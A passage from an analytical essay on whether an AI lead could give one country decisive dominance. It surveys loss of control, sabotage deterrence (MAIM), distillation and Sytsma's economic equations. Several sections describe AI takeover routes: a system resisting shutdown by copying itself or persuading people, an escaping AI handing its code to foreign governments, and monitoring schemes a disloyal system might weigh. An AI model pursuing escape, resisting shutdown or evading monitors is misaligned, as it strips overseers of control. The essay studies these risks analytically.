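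Competition between states may make this worse. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their interests, and states that put power first to gain influence over those that do not. The most powerful systems would then come from governments that wanted to extend their reach. To dominate its rivals, such a government would have to build a system very good at deception, coercion and finding weaknesses, and rely on it never to use those skills at home.

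Rendall and colleagues also describe a security dilemma between people and their own AI. In a security dilemma, each side arms itself out of fear and so frightens the other. The controllers might fear that a system was gaining the upper hand, and the system might predict that they would try to shut it down. Both would then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. States can at least count some of each other's missiles and planes, but controllers would have much less to go on because a system's aims and abilities are hard to measure.

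A system could also exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that an escaping AI could send foreign governments copies of its source code, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. The best choices would be governments with little to lose and much to gain. If this happened, the holder would lose its lead and its control at the same time.

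If such a system reached the top of the hierarchy, it might leave governments in place. Empires have often let local rulers keep their palaces and collect taxes, as long as they obeyed on matters the empire cared about. The winning country would have no special standing. As Keep The Future Human points out, if humanity loses control to AI, the American government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China.

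Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but a system that seeks power may fail to get it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in the same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues think even an uncertain threat of this size deserves serious attention. This is a good case for caution, but it does not show that the winner would probably lose control.

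### When systems disobey

Controllers could lose power because AI takes it or because they hand it over. *Keep The Future Human* describes both routes and expects a mix of them in practice. The two routes need different remedies. More obedient systems would stop AI from seizing power, but would not help controllers who no longer understood what they were approving.

People who doubt that AI could seize power often say that its owners could shut it down. Rendall and colleagues call this a fallacy. A superintelligent system would have a strong reason to prevent a shutdown, and might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

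A better reply from believers in dominance is that a lead gives its holder time. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner writes that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. On this view, the holder with the largest lead is the most likely to keep control, and slowing down while rivals are close would give up that safety.

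The reply works only if the holder spends its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, noting that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also worry that early success could make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have made people assume that deterrence will always work.

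A holder might also keep control over systems that are not fully loyal. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a system would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. The holder could reduce that chance by dividing work among separate systems, limiting what each can access and using trusted systems to monitor the others. A disloyal system might then keep working indefinitely because it would expect rebellion to fail. This looks feasible for systems about as capable as people, but doubtful for the kind of system needed for dominance, because a system able to defeat a rival great power would have good reason to think a takeover was likely to succeed.

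### When systems obey and nobody can judge the work

Suppose the systems never disobey. A president asks how to respond to a foreign crisis and gets a plan that two thousand AI analysts have tested against millions of possible outcomes. The president cannot follow most of the reasoning, but the last forty plans worked well, so the president approves this one too. Keep The Future Human asks at what point the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". The president can still refuse, but has no basis for doing so without being able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and refusing might let a rival with similar advice gain the advantage.

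In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that if a friendly superintelligence knows better than people do what will make them happy and safe, the AI is in control. He expects the same result if people and machines share control, because the slower humans would have nothing useful to add and would eventually drop out.

Everyday experience suggests that this goes too far. A patient who takes a surgeon's advice has not lost control of the operation merely because the surgeon knows more. The patient can refuse, ask another surgeon, or decide that two good years at home are better than five in hospital. The patient still makes that choice even if the surgeon can predict it.

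The best answer from those who expect dominance relies on this difference between knowing how to do something and deciding what to do. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people may not need to approve each action if they keep effective authority over objectives, operating boundaries and the procedures for intervening. The newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar case about war. Military systems will make their own decisions from second to second, as driverless taxis already do, but generals can still choose where on the battlefield to send them and what kinds of target to attack. People also often discover what they want only when they see a concrete proposal. A chief executive looking at a factory blueprint, for example, may notice something she forgot to ask for. A reader objected that AI might eventually give better feedback than these people. It might find more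 faults in the blueprint than the chief executive would, but it would still need her to say what she wanted the factory for.

AI could even strengthen leaders' control of their own organisations. Sloan (2025), in *The cybernetic CEO*, notes that chief executives now pass orders down through long chains of people, and expects AI agents to give them far greater control. A president might use them to find out within an hour whether every embassy had carried out an instruction. This would solve part of the slow executive's problem, but the president would then depend on the agents that check officials instead of on the officials themselves.

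*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes ways to make approval more than a formality. Like professional advisers, AI systems would have to be loyal to their controllers, be open about their actions, and obtain informed consent for important decisions. Forecasting systems would help the controllers foresee the long-term consequences. The controllers would still rely on AI to explain AI, but they could check the forecasts against what happened and trust the systems with the best records.

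Judging a system by its results works well for decisions that recur and can be reversed. If a system predicts that a new timetable will shorten hospital queues, a minister can count the people waiting three months later and bring back the old timetable if the new one fails. This method works badly for a decision that comes only once. Suppose the system predicts that a rival will soon be able to disarm the country and recommends attacking within ten minutes. Its earlier forecasts don't show whether this one is right, and the president cannot undo an attack. The holder of a decisive lead would face several such decisions, including whether to disarm a rival by force and whether to make its own dominance permanent.

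Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are sceptical that AI would take over by out-strategising people, though they present their claims only as more likely true than false. One reason to agree is that chance limits how far ahead anyone can plan, however intelligent. Leaders with good AI tools might then remain competent judges of long-term strategy, but they would still have too little time to judge the many quick decisions that together determine which strategies remain possible.

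Part of the disagreement is about what counts as control. Chin and colleagues' definition requires only that a president set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, even with no idea how the systems do it. That president would not meet Aguirre's five conditions for control, which include understanding. The lack of understanding hardly matters while the systems work well, but once they start to pursue something slightly different from what the president wants, the president may not notice until the original goals can no longer be achieved.

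## The case that rivals catch up or strike first

People who hope for dominance and people who fear losing control both assume that somebody will get far ahead. Many foreign-policy analysts doubt that anyone will, and some expect rivals to use force before that happens.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China compete in several fields at once and that a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. American companies have the best models and far more computing power, but Chinese companies could still lead in selling cheaper, slightly weaker models around the world and in putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which two AI powers have different strengths. He thinks President Trump made this more likely in December 2025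 by allowing approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. The outcome of one race only partly determines the outcomes of the others. A country that already runs its ports and hospitals on Chinese models may not switch just because a Californian laboratory has better ones.

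Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations also describes a bipolar world, but is less sure it will last. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he writes that the gap between the AI powers and everyone else could widen if development keeps requiring enormous amounts of energy, chips and money, and if AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union would then never catch up. A lead could therefore be decisive against most of the world but not against the closest rival.

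Jacob Stokes argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that even a country that reached AGI first would have to turn it into economic growth, political influence and military strength. The report mostly considers what would happen if China got there first. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes finds that China does not currently pursue AGI as a formal national goal, though its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. Chinese investment in robots may also open a different route to general intelligence, through systems that learn how the physical world works. If that route proved better, an American lead in language models would matter less.

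Human institutions may slow the leader down as well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Their argument is about society in general and does not cover which country will lead. But if the leading country needs five years to reorganise its industry around a new model, a rival has that long to build a similar one.

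Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet run AI research by itself. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against a fully automated intelligence explosion in late 2026. It is weaker evidence against a growing lead, because AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose the questions. Institutions also slow some uses of AI more than others. A new drug has to wait for trials, but a government that feared for its survival could use a new cyberweapon the same week.

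### How a lead leaks

Rivals can read what the leader publishes, hire its staff, train their own models on its models' answers, or steal the models themselves. They can also download any model that a developer releases publicly.

Publications mostly spread general ideas. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and companies in both countries have built on it since. Public documents can also reveal much more than any single author intended. In November 2026 Reuters reporters used more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to work out how Chinese developers learn from American models (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). An intelligence service could study a rival's laboratories in the same way. The leading American companies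 now keep most of their designs secret, so their rivals probably learn less from public documents than they once did.

Secrecy works less well against departing staff. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Researchers who change employers know which experiments failed, and can save the new employer months of work without taking any files. China is well placed to benefit if more of its researchers return from abroad. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, although the United States attracts the most talented.

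A rival can also learn from a model without seeing inside it. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers to many questions and use them to train a weaker model. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

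American security agencies consider distillation central to how Chinese companies develop AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), concludes that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. The accusers have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with these companies and Washington wants to restrict them. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and Chinese officials have defended the practice as a standard technique. But the Reuters documents came from Chinese sources, and they also show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

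The Straits Times notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The leader can also defend itself. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut data harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI, whose defences were weaker, although that account relies largely on anonymous sources. If it is right, rivals can erode the American lead through whichever leading company protects its models least. Rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as much harder to stop.

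Theft would give a rival far more. A rival that copied a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, would need only enough chips to run it. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Stealing a model that had been kept secret would be harder, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states could get in. States may well try. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal a Chinese AGI if China builds one first.

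Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, and other developers have made over 180,000 variants of them, according to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Open weights also let American companies learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its own models using other developers' models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

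Open-weight releases mostly spread the follower's work, so they bring other countries closer to the frontier without directly narrowing the gap between the two leaders. If China's best public models are some months behind America's, any government with enough chips can be about as close. An American company trying to dominate the world would then face dozens of states with fairly advanced AI, not only China. This lasts only as long as developers keep releasing their weights, and a Chinese company that thought it was about to gain a decisive lead would have good reason to stop.

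### Sabotage before the lead is complete

A government that thinks it has too little time to catch up may attack instead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* considers what Chinese military planners might do if they believed the United States was about to build superintelligence. They could accept permanent subordination or use force to prevent it. That force could stop short of nuclear war, with limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centres, chip factories and research facilities. Such an attack could start a preventive war, which a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

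Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this danger into a source of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

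A state would start by spying on its rival. If it learned that the rival was about to let AI systems design their successors without human researchers, it might first issue a warning. If the project continued, it could secretly sabotage the training of new models and, as a last resort, destroy equipment or buildings. A rival that expected this response would have less reason to start the project. The threat of sabotage applies whether or not the rival could control its AI, because a superintelligence that obeyed its builder could be used to conquer other states, and one that escaped would endanger everybody.

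Hendrycks and Khoja think this threat is realistic because advanced AI is easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also want states to agree on a ladder of responses and to check each other's work, for example by inspecting data centres.

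*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, raised several objections. Mazarr later restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to attack those targets won't deter either country if neither believes it.

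How serious this is depends on what sabotage has to achieve. Stopping a great power's AI work for good might require hundreds of strikes, but delaying one project could take much less. If a cyberattack ruined three months of training, a rival three months behind might catch up. But the leader would keep its earlier models and its knowledge of how to build them, and it might retaliate. Sabotage therefore looks more credible as a way to buy time than to end a bid for dominance.

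The RAND paper also questions whether spies could judge a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war. Stokes shares part of this concern. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, he thinks AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because chips, data centres, software and skilled staff also have ordinary civilian uses. From outside, a data centre training a customer-service chatbot may look much like one training an AI to design weapons.

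Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. They argue that states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. They may be right, but the threats would then come before the inspections. Until inspections began, each government would have to rely on what its spies could find to decide whether to attack.

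A threat of sabotage also needs a trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the trigger, meaning a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI helps people. But the boundary is likely to be blurred. If AI systems did nearly all the work while a few people approved the experiments, one government might call it assisted research and another a bid for dominance.

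Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. The comparison is helpful but incomplete because, unlike a state that attacks a power grid, a company that automates a little more of its research each month may not realise that a foreign government now regards it as a threat.

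In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds that the proposal does not meet established conditions for successful deterrence. One of his worries is that rivals would have no time to respond if autonomous research led to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect that process to take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier warning line if necessary.

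Even a credible threat of sabotage might not stop a determined state. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. This argument is strongest if the threat covers all advanced AI. If the threat covers only fully autonomous research, a state that holds back can keep its data centres and sell its existing models, which it may lose by going ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state preparing for sabotage would have to divert money from research to protection.

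Mazarr thinks that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Each side would watch the other for the moment to strike, which neither can define, and this could create what the RAND authors call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney likewise argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack gives the victim a clear signal to respond to, and that MAIM has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but say that their proposal does not rely on retaliation, because sabotage can prevent the rival from finishing its project. This answers Wildeford and Delaney's comparison but not Mazarr's worry about accidental war.

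Two governments could end up sabotaging each other's AI projects even though both would be better off if neither did. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each country gains 3 if neither commits sabotage and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage then raises a country's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other holds back, and from 0 to 1 if it doesn't. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

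In Root's model, repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make matters worse. Shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation. The model therefore supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that rivals have strong reasons to sabotage each other, but gives less support to their hope that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace.

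Several RAND researchers would prefer to make attacks fail. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, spreads out and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. This advice partly conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Well-protected data centres would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would also make it harder for others to stop one state from pulling ahead.

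Mazarr is willing to take that risk because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one country disarm another. He also finds little sign that Chinese experts see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. Most accounts suggest they expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. Governments that expect to catch up have little reason to start a war. The danger would grow if those governments came to share the American belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first will win everything.

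### What rivals cannot copy

People who expect dominance can answer that most of these leaks give rivals only an older model. A company that trains on Claude's public answers is learning from a finished system, while Anthropic may be using a better one in private. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, had trouble copying even the best public model. According to Infobae, it tried to extract the hacking abilities of Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

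Hendrycks and Khoja oppose a bid for dominance, but they agree with Aschenbrenner that even a short lead could matter. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated AI research might still leap ahead to superintelligence. Rivals could not close that gap by copying the leader's public models, because the new discoveries would be in unreleased systems.

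But old models can help rivals make new ones. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba had also used Claude to develop its own training infrastructure and to study new model designs. A model that speeds up research for its maker can do the same for a customer, including one that uses false accounts. The leader could keep its best research systems to itself and accept the loss of income. Rivals would then have to steal the weights or recruit people who had worked on the systems.

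Keeping the systems secret would protect the lead from copying, but would also make rivals less sure how far behind they were. A government that saw only the leader's public models could not tell whether the private ones were six months or ten years ahead. If it assumed the worst, it would have a stronger reason to attack.

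## Whether an AI lead compounds economically

Rivals who copy, buy or steal the leader's work catch up only if they improve faster than the leader does. The leader can keep improving too, because better AI helps it build the next AI and the income from AI pays for more data centres. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses a set of equations to work out when these forces shrink a lead and when they make it compound.

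Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it keeps widening by itself until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time. Suppose one country is 10 per cent richer than another because it adopted AI a year earlier. The other can invest and catch up, unless the extra income produces further growth faster than the follower can respond, which would make the advantage decisive. The term covers only income, and Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer country could make others obey it. Sytsma also accepts that even a decisive advantage could end if conditions changed.

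### The equations

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be countries or alliances. It tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is (the technology gap, T), how much work they have AI do (the deployment gap, D), and how much they have in chips, data centres and power to run it (the hardware gap, H).

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. With Y for the gap in income per person and a prime for the yearly rate of change, Sytsma's equations are, in slightly simpler notation:

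T′ = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

D′ = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

H′ = ψ + μY + λ₃H

| Symbol | What it stands for | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The head start in technology, deployment and hardware, from causes such as better laboratories or friendlier rules. It begins to fade after 3 to 24 months. | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | The effect of a technology gap on itself. It is negative if the follower learns from the leader and closes the gap, and positive if better AI helps the leader pull further ahead. | −0.30 to 0.50 |
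| λ₂ | How fast the deployment gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader's uses of AI and the leader runs out of new ones | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast the hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's AI improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
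| μ | How much a higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |

For example, if the leader had a better model, its insurers might let AI handle claims (ρ). Developers would see from these claims where the model fails and could improve it (β), and some of the insurers' savings would pay for new data centres (μ). The expression min(D, H) means the smaller of the two gaps. If insurers want a million AI clerks but there are only enough chips for half a million, developers learn from half a million.

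Income also depends on ordinary capital such as factories and lorries. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap Y is T + D. If they respond slowly, Y starts at about 70 per cent of T + D and rises as they build more capital.

### When a gap closes and when it widens

Setting φ, ξ and ψ to zero shows what happens once the head start has faded. If technology gaps affected only themselves, the first equation would be T′ = λ₁T, and after t years the gap would be its starting size times e^(λ₁t). The gap would halve about every five years if λ₁ were −0.14 and double about every five years if λ₁ were +0.14. Because the gap is a logarithm, doubling at that rate would turn a twofold lead into a fourfold lead after five years and a sixteenfold lead after ten.

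Now add deployment, and assume there is plenty of hardware. The equations become T′ = λ₁T + βD and D′ = ρT + λ₂D. Suppose both gaps would shrink if left alone, so that λ₁ = −a and λ₂ = −b, where a and b are positive. The technology gap widens when βD is larger than aT, which means that D/T is above a/β. The deployment gap widens when ρT is larger than bD, which means that D/T is below ρ/b. Both can widen together only if a/β is smaller than ρ/b, which gives the condition

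βρ > ab

If the condition holds, even a tiny lead grows, because deployment improves the technology and better technology increases deployment. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. If the left side is smaller, any lead eventually fades. Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though the follower is still copying the leader. If λ₁ is positive, the technology gap widens even without the feedback from deployment.

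A shortage of hardware changes the loop. The leader can then use only as much AI as its hardware can run, so H takes the place of D. If capital adjusts quickly, the same reasoning shows that the gaps widen when

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

Suppose λ₁ is −0.15, λ₃ is −0.20 and μ is 0.05. The right side is −0.15 × −0.15, or 0.0225, so β has to be above 0.45. In this case the shortage slows the leader but also protects its lead, because the richer country can afford more of the scarce hardware. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. The moat requires heavy investment. With μ at 0.003, which Sytsma chose to match spending on cloud computing in 2025, β would have to be almost 10, but the highest value in the simulations is 1. The top of the range for μ, 0.10, represents a wartime mobilisation.

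In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows or fades, whatever its initial size, so a three-month lead can grow and a two-year lead can fade. A real follower might catch up faster when it is far behind, because it has more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap would then level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations and picked the values for each at random from the ranges in the table. The runs also differed in the length of the head start and in how quickly capital adjusted. Depending on these two settings, the gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, and the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent. In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average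 only about 30 per cent richer.

A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. When capital adjusted quickly, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent after a three-month head start to 62 per cent after a two-year one.

For one of two equal economies to become a hundred times the size of the other in 20 years, the ratio between them must grow by about 26 per cent a year (1.259²⁰ ≈ 100). The leader would have to grow by 26 per cent a year if the follower didn't grow at all, and by about 30 per cent if the follower grew by 3 per cent (1.03 × 1.259 ≈ 1.297). By comparison, China's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year in its fastest decades. A leader with a hundredfold advantage that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output every year.

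Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λ₁). The hardware moat drove 80 of the other 82 runs and the development flywheel drove only two, because a growing flywheel usually runs short of hardware. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to that gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

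Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its data centre construction. Under containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gaps averted, with self-reinforcing progress | Hundredfold gaps averted, without it |
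|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Denial fails against self-reinforcing progress partly because Sytsma gave it a small effect. The medium version lowers λ₁ by 0.04, so it can make λ₁ negative only if λ₁ starts below 0.04. A run with λ₁ at 0.30 continues at 0.26. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more, such as sabotaging its main laboratories, might work better, but Sytsma did not test one.

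Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it begins early but only an eighth if it begins once the gap is fivefold. It fits the other runs less well, because in those, strong denial begun at a fivefold gap works about three times as often as weak denial, and starting it earlier makes little difference.

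A follower also needs some control over the leader's supplies. The United States leads in both models and chips, so China would have to withhold other things, such as minerals and components.

### Why the percentages are not forecasts

Sytsma gave every value in a range the same chance of being picked. The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of it lies above zero, which made that share of runs certain to diverge. If the range had stopped at 0.10, the share would have been only 25 per cent. The high share of hundredfold gaps therefore depends heavily on the choice of range, and Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts.

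Given the ranges for β and ρ, the lead also usually widens until hardware runs short, even when the follower copies as fast as Sytsma allows. The largest possible value of ab is 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. If β and ρ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their product is larger than that about 65 per cent of the time. Sytsma acknowledges that no historical evidence exists for the value of either β or ρ.

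The upper limit of λ₁ comes from estimates of what would happen if AI took over AI research. Better software already has about the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, which is 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automating AI research might quadruple this rate, adding 3 × 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed, for simplicity, that half of the gain affects the technology gap and that a quarter of it stays with the leader. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.50. If only a twentieth of the gain stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.1.

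The calculation also fits the equation only loosely. It estimates how much the gap would grow each year, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing gap, T. The two agree only when T is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the equation makes the leader pull away faster than the calculation supports.

The equations place no limit on a widening gap. With λ₁ at 0.50, the logarithm of the gap grows about 22,000-fold in 20 years, which turns a 10 per cent lead in technology into a ratio with more than 900 digits. No real economy could do this, so the equations are more useful for finding the point at which a lead begins to grow than for predicting its size 20 years later.

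Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. If people remain necessary for some of the work, each additional AI worker adds less, and deployment feeds back more weakly into income. Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions slow the use of AI, which is a reason to expect this for some years at least.

Finally, Sytsma assumes that the systems reliably do what their operators intend. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that control is hardest when systems improve very rapidly, so this assumption matters most in the runs with self-reinforcing progress, which produce nearly all the hundredfold gaps. If the leader's systems escaped control in such a run, its economy might still grow to a hundred times the size of the follower's, but its government would no longer decide how to spend the income.

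### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, examined how the leading AI country might come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Forethought, the research group that published the essay, says in a summary that such a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

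Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson argues that growth may speed up for a time after AGI, for instance because extra output pays for more AI workers, which raise output again. During that time, the larger economy would grow faster because of its size.

Suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that an economy of size 1 grows by 2 per cent a year and one of size 2 by 4 per cent. A leader of size 2 and a follower of size 1 start with the leader producing 67 per cent of their joint output. After twelve and a half years, the leader's share has risen only to 75 per cent. After just under 25 years, the leader has reached size 200 and the follower just under 2, which gives the leader 99 per cent of joint output.

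The follower in this example starts 25 years behind on the same path. If it were only six months behind, the leader would have to grow almost 5,000-fold before its share reached 99 per cent. Growth on that scale would run into physical limits. If energy use rose in proportion to output, an American economy 5,000 times its present size would need several times the energy in all the sunlight that falls on American land. More efficient machines would ease this limit, as would energy and materials from space, which Davidson also considers.

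Land and minerals create a similar problem. The United States has about 6 per cent of the world's land, and its factories would probably need materials from abroad. Countries that owned scarce materials could charge more for them and share in the growth. Trade would also help the follower if the AI services it bought from the leader made its economy grow faster. This may be why Forethought adds that the leader could outgrow the world only if it tried hard to. A government that let its companies sell their best AI everywhere would give up part of its lead.

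Theft might become less of a threat as the lead grew. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did all the research, because no person would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. This again depends on the systems obeying, since an AI that escaped and sent its source code to foreign governments, as Gloor imagined, would cause a leak without a human spy.

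Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, according to the Forethought newsletter. In the example with a 25-year head start, they would have plenty of time to act but would see little reason to do so for most of it. The leader needs almost 22 years to reach 90 per cent of joint output and less than three more to reach 99 per cent.

### Whether the gap is widening now

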